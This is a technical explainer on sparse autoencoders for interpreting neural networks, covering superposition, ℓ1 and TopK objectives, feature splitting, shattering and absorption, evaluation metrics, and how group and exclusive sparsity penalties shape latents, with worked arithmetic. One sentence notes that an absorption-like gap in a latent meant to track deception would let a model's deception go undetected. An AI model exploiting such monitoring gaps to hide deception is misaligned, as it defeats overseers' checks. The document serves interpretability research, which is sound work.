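# Exclusive and group sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

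## Sparse autoencoders and the ways their concepts go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. Each layer of a language or vision model turns an input, such as a token (a word or a piece of one) or a patch of an image, into a long list of numbers called an activation. Nobody chooses what the entries of that list mean. The SAE rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name.

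The hope often fails, and much of the trouble comes from the sparsity penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps the number of active entries small. The usual penalty applies to each entry separately. Two alternatives apply to sets of entries: group sparsity encourages the members of a set to be active together, and exclusive sparsity discourages it. Whether either helps depends on what goes wrong without it.

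### Why single neurons mix concepts

A neuron here is one entry of the activation. The usual explanation for its mixed meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes for all three concepts, and its value is −0.5 for both the second and the third. The two values together still identify the concept as long as only one is present at a time. Superposition therefore works because concepts are rare, and an SAE relies on the same rarity to separate them.

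Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured the mixing by taking the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept in a labelled dataset and computing how far these sets overlapped. When the concepts were four parts of speech, all four shared about 38% of the top neurons in the base model and about 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 latents (coordinates of the SAE's code). The SAE reduced the mixing considerably, but much of it remained.

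Some researchers dispute this premise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Nick Cammarata argues in a 2026 essay, cited in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), that neurons which look mixed often detect a single coherent pattern. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues studied entries of a layer's hidden state rather than the neurons inside an MLP block. Vocabulary also plays a part, since a pattern without an English name looks like a mixture to an English speaker.

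### Encoding, decoding and the cost of an active latent

An SAE handles an activation x in two steps. The encoder computes a score for every latent and replaces negative scores with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its latent:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, dⱼ is the direction that belongs to latent j, and training sets W, b, c and all the directions. The number of latents m is usually larger than the length of x. Without further pressure the SAE could rebuild x with thousands of small contributions that mean nothing individually, so the standard objective adds a charge for activity:

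loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The term in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the code, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Many implementations also fix the length of each dⱼ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every latent and doubling the length of every dⱼ, without becoming any sparser.

As a side effect, the ℓ1 penalty makes active latents too small. If one latent alone should carry a contribution of size a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, which is too small by λ/2 however clearly the concept is present. TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest scores for each input, setting all others to zero, and training on reconstruction error alone. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

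The two rules also differ in what makes a latent fire. Zhang and colleagues point out that under ReLU, each latent's activity depends only on its own score. Under TopK, a latent with a clearly positive score is still set to zero if k others score higher. A latent in a TopK SAE may therefore be inactive even though the encoder detected its concept.

### What can happen to a concept

A latent is monosemantic to the degree that it responds to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found a latent for which the images that activated it most strongly were all close-ups of koalas.

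A polysemantic latent responds to several unrelated concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Someone who looked only at its strongest examples would miss the political words.

Feature splitting divides one concept among several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for the concept "starts with L" in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They found one latent for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. They do not regard this as a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful.

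Shattering, also called tiling, happens when an SAE splits a continuous concept into separate latents for different parts of its range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues showed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that a language model's activations for temperature, age, colour and the days of the week lie along smooth curves and surfaces. An SAE could capture the temperature curve with a small fixed group of latents that all fire at every temperature and change gradually in value as it rises. It could also shatter the curve, using separate latents for freezing, mild and hot weather. Each latent would then look like a detector for one kind of weather, and no single latent would show that temperature is a scale. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs tend to fall between these two cases, with many redundant latents covering overlapping parts of the range, which they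 call dilution.

Absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that appears to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the usual amount. To check that the model relies on that component, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, and this changed the model's spelling answer far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

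Someone monitoring a model through the first latent would see no activation on "short". This is harmless for a first letter, but a similar gap in a latent meant to track deception would let some deception go undetected.

### Why an ordinary penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues give a short proof that absorption lowers the ℓ1 penalty. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so f₂ never appears without f₁. Now let a number δ between 0 and 1 measure the degree of absorption:

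- The encoder reads latent 1 along f₁ − δf₂, and latent 2 along f₂.
- The decoder gives latent 1 the direction f₁, and latent 2 the direction f₂ + δf₁.

At δ = 0 each latent has its own concept. At δ = 1 the "short" latent carries both.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | ℓ1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone ("sun") | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |
| neither ("table") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

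The reconstruction is perfect in every row, whatever δ is. For "short" the decoder returns (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which is f₁ + f₂. Only the cost changes. If both concepts occur with probability p₁₁ and "starts with S" occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

and it falls steadily as δ rises. Accuracy gives no reason to stop, so the objective prefers full absorption.

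The direction f₂ + δf₁ is longer than 1, which an SAE with unit-length directions does not allow. Rescaling it to unit length changes the penalty in the "short" row to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

Chanin and colleagues' proof covers only one family of weights, so they also ran an experiment to test whether training finds them. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular concepts, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare concept occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two concepts. At those rates, the formula gives a sparsity penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25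 with it, so a reduction of one sixth was enough to produce absorption.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent stayed on for "short"-type inputs as a weak correction, at 0.22 instead of its usual 1.00, and dropped to zero when the concept was fainter. The effect does not depend on the ℓ1 term. Under TopK, full absorption improves reconstruction by freeing one of the k places for another concept, and Chanin and colleagues also measured absorption in TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found that, in the TopK SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher.

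In both cases the objective penalizes "starts with S" and "short" separately, as if they were unrelated. Chanin and colleagues suggest trying structured sparsity, including the group penalty, among other remedies.

### The activation matrix and two kinds of group

A structured penalty needs groups, and we can form them in two quite different ways. The results of running an SAE on several inputs can be written as a table called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per latent. The numbers below are invented.

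| Input | "starts with S" | "short" | "furniture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| short | **1** | **3** | 0 |
| stool | 2 | 0 | *1* |
| table | 0 | 0 | *2* |

The bold cells form a group of latents for one input, "short", and hold the values of two latents, (1, 3). The italic cells form a group of inputs for one latent, "furniture", and hold its values on two related inputs, (1, 2).

The plain ℓ1 penalty on this table is 11, the sum of all its cells, and rearranging the numbers would not change it. The structured penalties do depend on position. The group penalty sums the ℓ2 norms of the groups, the exclusive penalty sums their squared ℓ1 norms, and either formula works on either kind of group. On the bold cells, the choice of formula determines whether two latents share an input or compete for it. On the italic cells, it determines whether one latent responds to both inputs or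 only one. The term "group sparsity" therefore doesn't specify the penalty's main effect unless we also know what the groups contain.

The failures show up as patterns in the same table. A polysemantic latent's column has nonzero entries in unrelated rows. Splitting replaces one column with two, each holding part of the original entries. If the rows are ordered along a continuum, such as cold to hot, shattering produces a diagonal band in which each latent covers a few neighbouring rows. Absorption leaves a zero in a column where there should be an entry. With perpendicular unit-length directions, it would change the row for "short" from (1, 3, 0) to (0, 3.16, 0) and reduce that row's ℓ1 penalty from 4 to 3.16.

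### Measuring monosemanticity

Pach and colleagues score a latent by how similar its activating images are to one another. The calculation runs as follows.

1. A separate image model turns each image in a large test set into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
2. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
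3. Each pair of images gets a weight rₙₘ, the product of the two rescaled activations, so a pair counts fully only if both images activate the latent strongly.
4. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images: Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The researchers cannot have computed their scores this way, because a latent that fires on few images would then score close to zero, and they report scores up to 1.00.

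Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1, 1 and 0.1 on two koalas and a truck. The similarity is 0.9 between the koalas and 0.1 between either koala and the truck. The weights for the three pairs are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.92/1.2, or about 0.77. The weak response to the truck lowers the score a little from the 0.9 that the koalas alone would give.

The score reliably matches human judgment only when two scores differ widely. For 1,000 pairs of neurons or latents, Pach and colleagues showed annotators the 16 images that most strongly activated each one and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. With embeddings from the image model DINOv2, the score matched the majority vote on every pair whose scores differed by more than 0.8, but on only 56% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1. Small gains in the score are therefore hard to interpret. Absolute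 values are also hard to interpret because they depend on the embedding model. The original neurons of CLIP average about 0.01 with DINOv2 embeddings and about 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. The published method covers only images.

A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on the inputs that activate a latent. If an SAE replaced a latent that fires on all dogs with ten latents for ten breeds, each of the ten would probably outscore the original, because pictures of one breed resemble each other more than pictures of dogs in general do. A latent can therefore score as highly monosemantic while covering only a fragment of its concept. Pach and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their widest SAEs, which have 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, the best latent scores 1.00. That score requires the activating images to have practically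 identical embeddings, so they seem more likely to be a handful of near-duplicates than examples of a well-learned concept.

The separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues has the same gap. It measures how distinct a latent's activation values are for different concepts, and any latent whose activations all come from one concept gets the maximum score, even if it covers few of that concept's cases.

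Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, passed them through two language models, and scored several types of SAE on disentanglement and completeness. Disentanglement is high when each latent predicts only one concept, and completeness is high when a single latent is enough to predict a concept. Most latents predicted only one concept, so the SAEs would have looked successful on disentanglement alone. But completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier generally needed about ten latents before it stopped improving.

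### Tests for splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues test for splitting using labelled examples of a concept, such as tokens that start with L. They train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the concept from the k most useful latents. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They count a split if adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped clearly with the second latent for L but stayed roughly flat for N.

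The researchers chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at examples in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. It suits a concept split into two or three large pieces. But if 100 latents each cover a separate 1% of a concept and never fire on anything else, the first latent alone gives an F1 of about 0.02, and each further latent adds less than 0.02. No step reaches 0.03, so the test misses the split. The test can also report a split that isn't there, because an added latent may raise F1 by marking the probe's false positives without being a piece of the concept.

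Noise may also affect differences this small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard suite of SAE tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probes on a single latent, accuracy differences below 0.035 between two single runs were not reliable. Accuracy differences across runs aren't directly comparable to an F1 jump within one run, but a threshold of 0.03 leaves little margin for noise. The audit did not cover the suite's absorption metric.

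The absorption rate picks up where the splitting test ends. For each letter, the steps are these:

1. Take the main latent for the letter, or all its pieces if the test found a split.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are at zero although a probe on the full activation recognises the letter.
3. On each such token, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's spelling answer, by approximating the effect of setting that latent to zero.
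4. Count an absorption if the top contributor points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

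They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly and so does not count as missing, and cases where several latents take over together. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to another position in the text, so changes at the original token no longer affect the answer.

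General and specific latents can be paired by computing how often the general latent is active when the specific one is, but Cao and colleagues show that this coverage measure can mislead. One latent in their study fired on 20% of all tokens with no discernible meaning, so it was wrongly identified as the parent of many others. The time latent was wrongly identified as the parent of one about political parties. Absorption can also make the measure miss a real parent, because a fully absorbed general latent never fires on the specific cases and its coverage of them is zero.

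Measured absorption also may not always involve a hierarchy. In one of the TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the latent closest to "starts with S" missed 682 tokens that start with s. A latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them, but it also fires on "estanding", which starts with e. Almost none of the absorbing latents they studied fired on a strict subset of the general latent's concept, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the letter. The two-concept proof describes a child that takes over from its parent, but much of what the absorption rate counts in a real language model may be overlap between neighbours. A penalty built around parent–child pairs would not necessarily address that overlap.

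## The two penalties and the incentives they create

The group penalty comes from statistics and the exclusive penalty from machine learning, and both are older than the use of SAEs to interpret language models. Both build on the lasso, a regression method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. The lasso adds the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the prediction error, which sets many of the weights to zero. The ordinary SAE objective likewise adds the ℓ1 norm of the code to the reconstruction error, which makes the code sparse.

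### From regression weights to latent activations

The lasso treats every weight separately, which is awkward when several weights belong to one question. Suppose a survey records which of four regions a person lives in. A regression would typically code the answer as three yes-or-no variables, and it makes little sense to keep one of the three and drop the others. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied a method that keeps or drops the whole set, now known as the group lasso. They credit the penalty to a 1999 proposal by Bakin. It adds up the ℓ2 norms of the groups:

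group penalty = sum over groups of √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₚ²)

Here z₁ to zₚ are the entries of one group. In regression they are weights, and in an SAE they are cells of the activation matrix.

Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, addressed groups whose members compete instead of varying together. Suppose several classifiers each recognise one topic from the words in a document, and a group holds the weights of one word across all the classifiers. A word like "goalkeeper" is strong evidence for sport and useless for most other topics, so only a few weights in its group should differ from zero. The exclusive lasso encourages this by squaring each group's ℓ1 norm:

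exclusive penalty = sum over groups of (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₚ|)²

Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021), in *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*, describe the two penalties as the same pair of norms in reverse order. The group penalty uses ℓ2 inside each group and ℓ1 across groups, while the exclusive penalty uses ℓ1 inside and ℓ2 across. Strictly, the exclusive penalty is the square of the ℓ1,2 norm. Huang and Liu (2015), in *Exclusive Sparsity Norm Minimization with Random Groups via Cone Projection*, prefer the squared form because it is easier to minimise and gives the same solution once the penalty weight is adjusted.

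Researchers first used the group lasso by itself in neural networks, for example to remove whole neurons. Yoon and Hwang (2017), in *Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks*, then applied both penalties to a network's weights, using the group penalty to make weights share features and the exclusive penalty to make them fit different ones. Their networks were smaller and performed better than the originals. Training removes a weight permanently, whereas an SAE's activations change with every input. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, applied Yoon and Hwang's formulas to SAE activations on regions of an image, and *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reuses that scheme with corrections for the size and number of regions.

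### What competes with what

The exclusive penalty makes members of the same group compete with each other, but does not make groups compete. Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via ℓ1,2-norm*, describe the group lasso as producing sparsity between groups and the exclusive lasso as producing it within them.

Specialists sometimes confuse the members with the groups. Barlaud, Chambolle and Caillau (2019), in *Robust supervised classification and feature selection using a primal-dual method*, classify biological samples using measurements such as gene activity. Each row of their weight table contains the weights for one gene, each column contains those for one class, and their formulas treat each row as a group. The group penalty therefore keeps or drops a gene for all classes together, and the exclusive penalty makes the classes compete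 for the gene. But they say the exclusive penalty makes a selected gene suppress other genes in the same class, which would happen only if the columns were the groups.

The members that compete within a group can themselves be groups, so the competition between groups that Liao and colleagues describe still fits the definition. For each latent, they first take the ℓ2 norm of its activations on the patches in each image region. The exclusive penalty then treats all of that latent's region norms as one group, so the regions, each a group of patches, compete for the latent. Suppose a latent has activations of 3 and 4 on the two patches of one region, and 0 and 1 on the two patches of another. The region norms are 5 and 1, and the penalty is (5 + 1)² = 36. Without the activation in the second region, it would be 25.

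Liao and colleagues also write that the exclusive penalty, with columns as groups, prevents different columns from sharing active rows. The formula alone does not do this, because it penalizes each column separately and then adds the results. Suppose two latents each fire with strength 1 on one of two inputs. If both fire on the first input, their columns are (1, 0) and (1, 0). If they fire on different inputs, the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 in both cases. With rows as groups, it would be 2² + 0² = 4 when the latents share an input and 1² + 1² = 2 when they don't.

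When columns are the groups, two latents affect each other only through reconstruction or a shared limit such as TopK, so only these can keep them from duplicating each other. For example, if one latent already supplies part of an activation, a second latent that adds the same part again makes the reconstruction worse.

### The price of one more activation

Each penalty's incentives depend on how much it increases when one more entry becomes active. ReLU makes every activation zero or positive, so we can ignore the absolute values. The table shows the increase in each penalty from adding an activation of 0.5 to an empty group and to a group that already has an activation of 3 in another entry.

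| Penalty | Empty group | Group with a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Exclusive | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The group penalty favors adding activations to groups that are already active. If a group has one activation of 3, adding another of 0.5 raises its penalty only from 3 to √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04, while the same activation in an empty group would add 0.5. The exclusive penalty favors spreading activations across groups, because the same addition raises the penalty from 3² = 9 to (3 + 0.5)² = 12.25, compared with an increase of only 0.25 in an empty group.

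The derivative of each penalty with respect to an entry zᵢ is the rate at which the penalty grows as that entry increases. Under the group penalty, this rate is zᵢ divided by the group's ℓ2 norm, which is zero for an inactive entry in an active group. For the first entry in an empty group, the rate is 1. Under the exclusive penalty, the rate is twice the group's ℓ1 norm and is the same for every entry in the group. *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso* (Campbell and Allen, 2015) halves the penalty so that the rate equals the group's ℓ1 norm.

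Huang and Liu describe what happens when a model needs only one of two nearly identical variables in separate groups. The group penalty favors the variable whose group already has more active members, while the exclusive penalty favors the one whose group has fewer. In an SAE where each latent's inputs form a group, the group penalty increases less when a new input is added to a latent that already uses many inputs, and the exclusive penalty increases less when the input is added to a latent that uses few.

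The first entry in a group adds little to the exclusive penalty only if it is small. An activation of 5 in an empty group adds 25 to the exclusive penalty, but 5 to the ℓ1 or group penalty. Doubling every activation doubles the ℓ1 and group penalties but quadruples the exclusive one, so a penalty weight that suits one layer of a model may be far too strong for a layer with larger activations.

Group size has a similar effect. If a latent's group is a batch of inputs, doubling the batch with similar inputs roughly quadruples the exclusive penalty and multiplies the group penalty by about 1.4. For the group lasso, Yuan and Lin multiply each group's penalty by the square root of its size. Otherwise, a large group of noise would look more important than a small one, because its ℓ2 norm grows with the number of entries. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* deals with the same problem by averaging over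 the patches of a region and dividing the exclusive term by the number of regions.

Both penalties reduce to simpler ones at the extremes of group size. If every group has one member, the group penalty is the ℓ1 norm, and the exclusive penalty is the sum of squares, or ridge penalty, which shrinks entries without favouring zeros. If one group contains every entry, the group penalty is the ℓ2 norm, and the exclusive penalty is the square of the ℓ1 norm.

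### Why co-activity is expensive

The competition inside a group comes from the square. For a group with three entries,

(a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc

The separate squares depend only on the size of each entry. A product such as 2ab is zero unless both entries are active, so the products penalize entries for being active together. For the group (3, 2, 0.5), the squares add up to 13.25 and the products to 17, for a total of 30.25.

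*Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2021) uses the products to explain why the exclusive penalty spreads nonzero entries evenly across groups. Each pair of nonzero entries in the same group adds a product to the penalty. Four nonzero entries form six pairs if they are all in one group, three pairs if they are split three and one between two groups, and two pairs if they are split evenly.

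The meaning of a pair depends on what each group contains. If a group contains one latent's activations on different inputs, the penalty penalizes the latent for responding to both inputs in a pair, whether or not they show the same concept. If a group contains several latents' activations on one input, it penalizes two latents for firing together. Under this second grouping, latents for concepts in a hierarchy are always penalized unless absorption stops them from firing together.

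In the earlier absorption example, suppose the latents for "starts with S" and "short" belong to the same group, and each dictionary direction has length 1. The table gives the penalty for the input "short" as the "short" latent absorbs more of the "starts with S" concept. Reconstruction is perfect throughout.

| Absorption | Activations | ℓ1 | Group | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
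| Half | (0.5, 1.12) | 1.62 | 1.22 | 2.62 |
| Full | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

Full absorption cuts the ℓ1 penalty by 29% and the exclusive penalty by half. An exclusive penalty on related latents therefore strengthens the incentive that causes absorption. The group penalty is the same with full absorption as with none, and is lowest halfway between. It would remove the incentive to switch the general latent off on "short", though it would not restore that latent to full strength. This supports the earlier suggestion of group sparsity as a remedy, provided that someone has grouped the right latents together.

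The group penalty also has a weakness here, because its ℓ2 norm measures the length of a vector, which rotation does not change. Yuan and Lin valued this property because it makes their results independent of how an analyst codes a survey answer. In an SAE, it means that (5, 0) and (3, 4) get the same penalty, although the first uses one latent for a concept and the second mixes the concept across two. The ℓ1 penalties are 5 and 7, respectively, and the exclusive penalties are 25 and 49.

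If activations can be negative, the group penalty therefore gives individual latents no reason to line up with individual concepts. The group may have a clear meaning even if its individual latents don't. ReLU helps by ruling out many rotations. For example, a rotation that takes one concept from (5, 0) to (3, 4) would take a perpendicular concept from (0, 5) to (−4, 3), but ReLU outputs can't be negative.

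### A strong group and a weak group

A worked example shows which entries each penalty removes. The shrinkage step, also called the proximal step, starts from a list of scores c and finds the values x that minimise

½‖x − c‖² + w × penalty

The first term keeps x close to the scores, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1, solving this problem also finds the best code for an input, where c is the code an SAE would use without the penalty.

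Take a strong group with scores (3, 2, 0.5) and a weak group with scores (0.5, 0.1, 0). For the exclusive penalty, use half the squared ℓ1 norm with w = 0.5. At the best solution, every surviving entry has lost the same amount, which equals w times the total of the survivors. If j entries survive and their scores add up to s, that amount is

ws / (1 + jw)

The only unknown is how many entries survive. Huang and Liu find the number by sorting the scores and adding one entry at a time. For the strong group, the steps are these:

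1. If only the 3 survives, the amount to subtract is 0.5 × 3 / 1.5 = 1. But the next score is 2, which is larger than 1, so it should survive too.
2. If the 3 and the 2 survive, the amount is 0.5 × 5 / 2 = 1.25. The remaining score of 0.5 is smaller than this, so it becomes zero and the search stops.
3. Subtracting 1.25 from the two survivors gives (1.75, 0.75, 0).

In the weak group, the first step is enough. If only the 0.5 survives, the amount subtracted is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.17. This is more than the next score of 0.1, so the result is (0.33, 0, 0).

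The other penalties have direct formulas, which Allerbo and Jörnsten set out side by side. The lasso subtracts a fixed threshold t from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The group lasso multiplies the whole group by 1 − t/‖c‖, or by zero if that number is negative. Setting t to 1.25 makes the lasso agree with the exclusive penalty on the strong group:

| Penalty | Strong group (3, 2, 0.5) | Weak group (0.5, 0.1, 0) |
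|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, threshold 1.25 | (1.75, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Group, threshold 1.25 | (1.97, 1.31, 0.33) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Exclusive, weight 0.5 | (1.75, 0.75, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0) |

Both groups contain a score of 0.5. The group penalty reduces it to 0.33 in the strong group and to zero in the weak one. The exclusive penalty has the opposite effect, leaving 0.33 in the weak group and zero in the strong one. The lasso reduces it to zero in both.

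The DataSlingers documentation for ExclusiveLasso, a statistical software package, gives a formula that explains the difference. With all other entries held fixed, the best value of an entry is its score minus w times the total of the other entries in its group, all divided by 1 + w, or zero if that is negative. In the strong group, the other entries total 2.5, so 1.25 is subtracted from the score of 0.5 and the entry becomes zero. In the weak group, no other entries are active, so the score is only divided by 1.5.

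The strong group also shows that the exclusive penalty can leave more than one nonzero entry. Campbell and Allen cite a proof that the penalty is the closest convex approximation to a rule allowing exactly one nonzero entry per group, but they say their method does not guarantee that result. Reducing (3, 2, 0.5) to one nonzero entry would require a penalty weight of at least 2, and at a weight of 2 that entry shrinks from 3 to 1. Selection rules such as TopK, which can also choose whole blocks of latents, avoid this shrinkage.

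The penalty does ensure that a group with a positive score never becomes empty. Campbell and Allen show this in a small simulation with 30 variables in five groups, where one variable in each group matters. As they raised the exclusive penalty, variables dropped out until one was left in each group, and the coefficients of those five never reached zero. The ordinary lasso eventually removed every variable. As they relaxed the lasso penalty, the first five variables to return came from only three of the groups, so several that mattered were missing.

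In an SAE with many groups of latents, the exclusive penalty alone would leave at least one latent active in every group with a positive score. This behavior is useful to a statistician who knows that every group contains something important. But most concepts are absent from most inputs, so an SAE needs something else, such as TopK or a group penalty, to keep whole groups inactive.

A ReLU encoder cannot carry out these steps exactly, because it computes each latent independently of the other latents' activations. If the group consists of latents, training can approximate the competition between them by subtracting part of one latent's direction from another's encoder direction. The absorbed latent in the earlier proof has this form, f₁ − δf₂.

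If the group consists of one latent's activations across inputs, lowering the latent's bias can produce much of the exclusive penalty's effect, since the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation in the group. A latent that fires a lot would get a lower bias and lose its weakest activations first. This could improve monosemanticity when the weak activations are mistakes, as with the latent for words about time that also responded weakly to "Republican", but it would also remove weak activations that are correct. The group penalty shrinks strong and weak activations in proportion, so it would keep both the mistaken and the correct ones as long as the latent stayed active.

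### One concept carried by one, two or four latents

Feature splitting concerns the columns of the activation matrix, so each group here consists of one latent's activations on all inputs. If a concept is present with strength 1 on four inputs, one latent could respond to all four, two latents could respond to two each, or four latents could respond to one each. The reconstruction is the same in all three cases if every latent has the concept's direction in the dictionary. The last row of the table adds a case where two identical latents both fire at half strength on all four inputs.

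| Arrangement | ℓ1 | Group | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, four inputs | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Two latents, two inputs each | 4 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Four latents, one input each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two copies at half strength | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, each column has an ℓ2 norm of √2 and an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the group penalty is 2√2, or about 2.83, and the exclusive penalty is 2² + 2² = 8. If m latents divide n inputs evenly, the group penalty is √(mn) and the exclusive penalty is n²/m. As m increases, the group penalty rises and the exclusive penalty falls. The ℓ1 penalty stays at n, so it does not directly favor splitting or merging.

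With these groups, group sparsity favours merging a concept into one latent, and exclusive sparsity favours dividing it. The same arithmetic applies if the four inputs show two unrelated concepts, because neither formula depends on what the inputs mean. An exclusive penalty strong enough to break up a polysemantic latent therefore also encourages monosemantic latents to split, and a group penalty that reunites a split concept also encourages unrelated concepts to share a latent.

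Reconstruction error discourages merging unrelated concepts much more than it discourages splitting one concept. Two unrelated concepts usually have different directions, and a single latent has only one direction in the dictionary, so merging them makes the reconstruction worse. Splitting one concept need not make it worse, since both latents can use the concept's own direction, or directions that fit their shares of the inputs even better. The main drawback of splitting is that the extra latents are no longer available for other concepts, which matters little in a very wide SAE. An exclusive penalty on columns therefore risks oversplitting, which the reconstruction term does little to correct.

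The encoder limits where a split can occur. If four inputs produced identical activations in the model, each latent would respond equally to all of them. A clean split requires a difference the encoder can detect, such as the one between lowercase and capital letters in the split latents for "starts with L". Continuous concepts such as temperature vary detectably along their whole range, so the exclusive penalty would also reward shattering them.

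A latent whose inputs are too similar to divide can still be copied. Two half-strength copies cut the exclusive penalty from 16 to 8, as much as dividing the inputs cleanly between two latents would. But the copies make the code worse by ordinary standards, because every input now activates two latents that mean the same thing. The ℓ1 penalty does not discourage copying either, since the halves add up to the same total. TopK does, because each copy takes up one of the k places.

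These results depend on each latent's inputs forming a group. If all the latents for one input form a group instead, every penalty equals 4 for the first three arrangements because each row contains a single 1. Splitting therefore changes neither the group penalty nor the exclusive penalty. Copying changes each row to (½, ½), which lowers the group penalty from 4 to 2.83 but leaves the exclusive penalty at 4. A group penalty on latents can thus encourage redundancy within a group, even though a group penalty on inputs discourages splitting.

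### Balancing the load

The preference for division is part of the exclusive penalty's general tendency to make groups equal. Chang, Nie and colleagues (2014) used the penalty to equalize cluster sizes in *Balanced k-Means and Min-Cut Clustering*. Clustering is the task of sorting unlabelled data points into sets. Their table has a row for every data point and a column for every cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster. Each column's total is the size of its cluster, so the exclusive penalty is the sum of the squared cluster sizes. For 12 points in three clusters, sizes of 4, 4 and 4 give 48, while sizes of 10, 1 and 1 give 102. Chang and colleagues prove that equal sizes always give the minimum.

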